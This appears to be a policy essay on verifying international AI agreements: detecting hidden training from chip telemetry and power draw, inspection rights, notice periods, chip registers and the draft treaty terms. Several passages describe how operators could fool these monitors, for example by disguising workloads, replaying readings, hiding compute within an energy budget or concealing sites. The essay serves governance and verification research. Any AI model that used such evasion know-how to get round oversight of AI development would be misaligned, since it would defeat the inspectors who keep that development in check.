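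Chips already measure their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari used such readings, taken once a second, to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases. The readings pass through software the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could invent them or replay old ones.

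Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The hardest disguise they tried reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a test for the brief dip in power when training updates the weights raised detection to at least 98%.

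Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on the same type of chip. His monitor learned the current pattern of the declared work, rather than that of training, and raised an alarm whenever the current didn't match that pattern. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

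That is fast enough to make the notice period irrelevant, provided that the reference recording is sound. If the recording leaves out some declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the inspectors know that something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training. The inspectors would have to control the recording closely, and the operator would know about it well in advance. Kimpson also used a small model on one chip, so the result may not carry over to thousands of chips working together.

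A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than 100,000 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training, in which chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. In their simulations, a detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an electricity supplier's half-hourly totals would be too coarse. A year of readings at two a second and four bytes each would take up about 250 megabytes, which an inspectorate could easily store.

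The most effective disguise in the study hid many of the five-minute samples, but the detector still caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model. The results are encouraging for a cheap sensor, though the power data came from a simulated data centre. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. Batteries that smooth out demand, which a data centre might install to help the grid, could hide the rhythm unless inspectors put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

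Power is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and a power meter doesn't measure any of these. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the effect on Nvidia A100 chips and found a way to hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity without changing its total energy use. The worst-case bound was 116%, because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

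If the inspectors could also re-run the declared work and knew more about how the chips were operating, the bound fell to 5.9%. In the hypothetical data centre, hidden work could still use the equivalent of 5,900 chips at full capacity, so inspectors would need snapshots or logs as well as a power meter.

### What a visit would still be for

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend combining such methods so that each compensates for weaknesses in the others. They judged that people could probably still get around the technical methods until research had advanced substantially. The 2026 experiments are part of that research, but most involved single chips or simulations.

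Their plan also relies on interviews and whistleblowers, which need little new technology. An operator can delete a log in a second, but its engineers will still remember a month-long training run when inspectors arrive. The usefulness of their accounts depends on how many people knew about the run and whether they feel safe talking.

If the inspectorate already had snapshots, hashes and power readings, its visits could focus on the equipment that produced them. Inspectors would check that nobody had moved a meter, opened a sealed device or run a cable around the network recorder. Short notice would matter again here, because someone can unplug an extra cable in seconds. Even inspectors who gave only two hours' notice might find just an empty socket, so they would also need cameras that were recording the cables before they gave notice.

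## What access rights to AI data centres would need

Meters, seals and network recorders are of little use to inspectors who cannot enter the building and check them. No international agreement yet gives anyone the right to do this at AI data centres. So far there are only some promises by American companies and a European law that covers AI models.

### Powers and promises in 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. If these do not show whether a provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model,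 including its source code, through the model's programming interface or other technical means.

The Commission sets a deadline in each request for access, as the EU AI Act does not fix a notice period. A provider that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 92 covers access to a model, not to a building, so officials could learn a lot about how one model behaves without finding out whether the same data centre had secretly trained another.

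In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI promised to match this. An evaluator who already works in the building has an advantage over a visiting inspector, because they can ask to see something without giving a day's notice. But both companies acted voluntarily, so nobody can compel them to give access to a particular room or to continue the arrangement.

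The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because it is not legally enforceable, auditors have no right under it to enter a data centre, however much notice they give, and governments have no right to send them.

### Proposals for international inspection

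Baker described in 2023 how inspectors could check AI chips with methods borrowed from nuclear treaties. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from a declared list and ask the operator to show them those chips. If an operator had removed 1% of the 100,000 chips in a hypothetical data centre, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Each site would also have to keep new chips for a minimum time, so that an operator could not claim to have just shipped out the chips inspectors asked to see.

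Other inspections would look for undeclared chips. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, search the remaining rooms and watch the exits in case someone tried to remove equipment before they found it. Baker wanted inspections to come often at short notice and at random times, but did not specify how many hours' notice to give. He presented the scheme to show that reliable checks were possible, and said explicitly that it was not a policy recommendation.

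The Additional Protocol left the notice periods for inspections under the safeguards agreement unchanged. Its two-hour notice applies only to complementary access alongside another visit to the same site. Baker mistakenly writes that the Protocol cut the notice for inspections under the agreement from 24 hours to two. A negotiator who relied on his version would think that states had generally agreed to let inspectors arrive at a nuclear plant with two hours' warning.

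Wasil and colleagues added visits to AI developers, where inspectors would review code and interview staff. They also described two ways to reduce the warning an operator gets. Inspectors could stay at some data centres permanently, or they could demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites on short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, though they did not specify how much notice.

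In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international AI agency that would start by testing models and monitoring chips remotely, and would try out audits of data centres only in its fifth phase. The auditors would visit only the largest clusters of chips and could limit themselves to checking whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on randomly chosen chips or racks. He did not specify a notice period for these audits. He considered full inspection a long-term goal, pointing out that the IAEA had existed for 13 years before states agreed on the model safeguards agreement.

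Waiting for the remote methods would delay verification, however, because many of them are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. In a 2025 report, Baker and colleagues suggested checking the floor plans of data centres, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to rule out hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

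The most detailed legal text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty, which is written for a coalition led by the United States and China and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to be present at the data centre and approve the training in writing before it began.

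The 12-hour figure in the draft is a travel time, not a notice period. Article V requires that inspectors can reach the declared sites, and suggests as one test that the journey from an airport with scheduled international flights take no more than 12 hours. While states are gathering their chips into those sites, they must provide "timely" access, a term too vague to set a notice period.

Challenge inspections would need approval from an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all the council's proactive decisions. If that rule applied to challenge inspections without exception, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

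### The terms beside those of the Protocol

The table compares the Protocol's terms with terms that might suit AI data centres. The terms in the right-hand column combine parts of these proposals with inferences from the nuclear cases, and no government has adopted them.

| Term | Additional Protocol | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Map and description of each nuclear site, updated yearly | Register of chips by serial number, updated at least every 90 days |
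| Grounds for a visit | None needed on a site; usually a question or inconsistency at undeclared locations | None needed at a declared data centre; specific evidence elsewhere |
| Notice if inspectors are already there | 2 hours | None for a short list of checks; 2 hours for other rooms |
| Notice elsewhere | 24 hours | 2 to 24 hours, depending on the training limit |
| Permitted checks | Looking around, sampling, radiation detectors, seals; at undeclared locations, only sampling at first | Counting and identifying chips, testing meters and seals, checking logs, interviewing staff |
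| Protection of secrets | Managed access, which the state may first request after notice | Rules that the parties settle when the state declares the site |
| Private owners | Left to each state's law | Access as a condition of the operator's licence; duties for large customers |
| Disputes | No deadline | Entry first, then a decision within days |
| Refusal | No automatic consequence | Automatic report to all parties and a halt to chip deliveries |

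### Declaring chips and freezing them in place

An AI agreement would mainly need states to declare chips, rather than buildings as the Protocol does. Under the draft treaty, a state must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists each cluster's location, its chips and the connections between them. States have 120 days to complete it and must update it at least every 90 days.

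The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip, and the treaty's technical body must approve the move first. This would help inspectors a great deal, because carrying racks out after receiving notice of a visit would itself be a violation. The Protocol has no such rule for a state that moves centrifuges out of a workshop the day before inspectors arrive. An operator also could not account for missing chips by saying that they had broken and been thrown away, since broken chips count as working until someone has destroyed them under supervision.

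An exception for emergencies lets the state report the transfer afterwards. An operator could invent an emergency, much as Iran claimed in 2003 that it could not find its keys. A tighter rule might allow emergency transfers only to another declared site, where inspectors could count the chips the next day.

### How short the notice would have to be

Inspectors should be able to enter a declared data centre without grounds for suspicion, as they can on a nuclear site. But the Protocol's ban on "mechanistic" checking should not carry over to data centres, because it would rule out drawing serial numbers from a list and checking that those chips are present. That check would expose a missing 1% of chips with a few hours' work.

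Once inspectors are inside, two hours' notice is too long for some checks, because an operator can unplug a cable or delete a file in seconds. An agreement could list a few checks that inspectors may make without notice, such as reading a serial number, testing a seal or looking at a meter. The operator needs little time to prepare for these, and they reveal nothing about a customer's work. Two hours' notice would be reasonable for a locked room elsewhere on the site if cameras already covered its doors. The unannounced inspections in the older safeguards agreement are a better model for the inspectors' arrival than anything in the Protocol.

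Even an unannounced visit might miss a short training run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the hypothetical data centre could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. With 24 hours' notice, the operator could start a forbidden run, finish it and still have 17 hours to remove the evidence. A limit that low requires continuous monitoring, and Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips until technical methods can replace that access.

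Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for stationing inspectors permanently outside a site. The United States and the Soviet Union each sent 30 people to live beside certain missile factories in the other country, where they checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile. According to Baker, the two sides later dropped this arrangement from the New START treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. At a data centre, it would detect racks being removed but not files being transferred out.

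An undeclared data centre has no meter or camera already in place, so the notice period should depend on how much forbidden training could take place at a site small enough to clear before inspectors arrive. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 72 chips per rack and a crew that removes ten racks an hour.

| Warning | Chips the crew could remove | Time those chips need for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
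|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,440 | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| 12 hours | 8,640 | 3.3 days | 11 months |
| 24 hours | 17,280 | 1.7 days | 5.5 months |

A stricter limit on training would require shorter notice. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the Protocol's 24 hours may be acceptable, because a secret site that a crew could empty in a day would need more than five months to exceed the limit. That leaves some time for satellite images or informants to reveal it. If the limit is 10²⁴, the same site could exceed it in less than two days, and inspectors would need to give closer to two hours' notice.

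These times depend on a guess about the crew. An operator who expected a raid would presumably put the racks on wheels so they could be moved quickly. It could also divide a training run among several small sites. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by treating chips in separate places as one cluster if a fast enough connection links them.

Travel time adds to the warning. If the government learns of a visit when the inspectors land, and the site is 12 hours from the airport, the operator may have 12 hours to act even if the treaty requires only two hours' notice. Inspectors could avoid this by living in the region and giving notice at the gate.

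Under the Protocol, the IAEA usually asks questions before it inspects a site. This would cause a longer delay if inspectors became suspicious of a warehouse, perhaps because someone had bought chips that appeared on no register. The IAEA may skip the questions in urgent cases. Nearly every case involving computer files would be urgent, so an AI agreement could let inspectors visit first and hear the explanation afterwards.

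### What inspectors may see

The Protocol's rule that inspectors take samples first at undeclared locations makes sense for uranium, but Baker found no obvious equivalent of environmental sampling for AI. Inspectors would therefore have to be allowed to look around from the start. The agreement could still limit the first step to finding out whether the building contained AI chips and roughly how many. The inspection of an ordinary warehouse would then be over within an hour or so.

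Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors at declared data centres compare serial numbers with the register, look for tampering, examine the chips' activity logs and review records of large training runs. They recognise that an operator could hide hardware or doctor the logs, which is a reason to interview staff as well. The agreement would have to state clearly that inspectors may do so, because it is disputed whether the Protocol already gives the IAEA wide authority to interview people. Baker believes that it does, but Goldschmidt, the agency's former safeguards chief, complained that it did not.

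Companies will object that inspectors could steal trade secrets, and such objections have stopped inspections before. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding a verification protocol to the treaty that bans biological weapons. An IAEA report that Baker quotes found no substantiated case of a leak of safeguards information since 1970. That record may not apply to AI, because an inspector who copied a file of model weights would have the whole product, while one who glimpsed a centrifuge would learn only something about its design.

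The draft treaty therefore forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. They would read sensitive material under supervision, and the system would log what they opened. Arms control treaties offer other ways to protect secrets. Under New START, the host put a soft cover over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. Hosts have also supplied some of the inspectors' instruments, which the inspectors could test on reference objects. At a data centre, the host could similarly lend a camera that photographs serial numbers and connects to nothing else.

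How well such rules work depends on how much the inspectors need to know. Belfield's auditors would see hardware and learn almost nothing about the models. Scher and colleagues would require developers to show the coalition all the code and data for any run above 10²² operations. They acknowledge that their system risks leaking sensitive information. A company would find Belfield's version far easier to accept, but his auditors would rely on monitoring equipment that does not exist yet. Until it does, better protection for trade secrets means that inspectors learn less about what the chips are doing.

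Whichever version governments chose, they should settle the details when a state declares a site. If the discussion could wait until after notice, as the Protocol allows, someone could delete files during an hour of argument about which screens to cover.

Another espionage worry for governments is that a register of data centres would tell an enemy where to strike. Scher and colleagues regard it as an advantage of concentrating chips in fewer places that other countries could more easily disable them. Baker points out that even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But those two countries could retaliate, and a smaller country with one large data centre might be less willing to disclose its location. Doing so would reveal less than it seems, since a building that draws 110 megawatts is hard to hide from a satellite.

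### Owners and their customers

The American procedure, in which the government needs a private owner's consent or a warrant, could not work with two hours' notice. It would be simpler to make access a condition of the licence to operate a large data centre, as American regulators do for nuclear plants.

A cloud data centre also has customers, who rent its chips and may be companies in another country. The owner may not know what a customer is running, and the customer may be the only one who can explain a training run or decrypt its records. An inspector could therefore have the owner's full cooperation and still not learn what the chips are being used for.

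Governments could deal with this through the rental contract. Anyone who rented more than a certain number of chips would agree to keep training records for a fixed period and to stop deleting them once notice arrived. The owner would need the technical means to block deletions without the customer's consent. Computing could continue in the meantime, so most customers would hardly notice. Belfield mentions a way to monitor customers that reveals even less. The auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be running an undeclared job, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

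The draft treaty would require more of owners, who might have to move their chips into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. An owner about to lose the building would have little reason to help the inspectors.

### Disputes and refusals

The 24-day limit in the Iran nuclear deal suited uranium traces better than it would suit computer logs. An AI agreement could let the visit go ahead and settle any dispute over access afterwards. If the two sides disagreed about one room, inspectors would seal it and wait for a ruling.

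But a seal on the door would not stop someone from deleting files over the network, so the operator would also have to disconnect the room's storage. That could interrupt service to thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the dispute, so both the operator and the inspectors would need a ruling within a few days. The draft treaty gives its technical body a similar emergency power to order a pause in a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

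A government could still refuse to let the inspectors in at all. To address this, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that the international agency had found compliant. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost its supply would fall behind even if it kept its existing chips.

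This penalty would work slowly, because a state that refused a visit could keep using its existing chips and might finish the run that inspectors had wanted to investigate. The penalty would also be weakest against the most important countries. The supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and it is hard to imagine the others cutting off the United States. Belfield thought that the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, in which case it would have no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

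An agreement could also treat a refused visit as evidence of a violation. The draft treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A similar presumption for refused visits would remove the incentive to keep inspectors out, but it would be harsh on a government protecting a real military secret. That government could avoid the presumption by offering other evidence within the same few days, such as sealed power records or a visit by inspectors from a country it trusted.

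### Cost

Baker's rough estimates suggest that money would not be the main obstacle. He estimated that the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres in 2023, and that fewer contained advanced AI chips. Visiting 1,000 sites three times a year would take 3,000 visits, about as many field visits as the IAEA makes in a year. The IAEA's 2022 verification budget was about $150 million, which would buy only a few thousand H100 chips.

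He also estimated the cost of interrupting work. If each nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, the total loss is about 0.002% of the world's economic output. His estimate for AI chips was 0.006%, even under the extreme assumptions that they produced all of the world's output and that examining one chip put 100 out of use for a day.

These sums cover occasional visits to large sites. The draft treaty would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100s, a size many universities and medium-sized companies could afford, and would station inspectors permanently at some of them. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body order a state to move its chips into fewer places if there were too many sites to monitor. That would lower inspection costs at the expense of everyone who had to move their chips.

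### Sites that nobody declares

Access rights help only if inspectors know which building to enter. Baker looked at four states where the IAEA had investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA was using its special post-war powers. None of the investigations began with the agency's ordinary procedures, although most of these states had no Additional Protocol in force at the time.

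AI inspectors might do better, because very few companies make or buy advanced chips in large numbers. Belfield thought a useful register could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a factory made 500,000 chips in a year and the declared sites had received 480,000 of them, inspectors would know that 20,000 were somewhere else. The IAEA has never had such a complete account of uranium, because the older agreements do not require states to account for the uranium they mine.

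The register would not include chips that companies sold before it began. Belfield expects these chips to matter less each year as better ones replace them. That is true for a developer who wants to build the most advanced model, but much less so under a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations, because 17,280 of today's chips could reach that limit in under two days, however fast newer chips become.

A state could also hide the building. Wasil and colleagues mention putting it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would attract less attention. Scher and colleagues propose searching for such sites with the help of intelligence agencies, police, purchase records and whistleblowers. Inspectors could confirm or dismiss a suspicion within hours of arriving, but they would usually need others to locate the site first.
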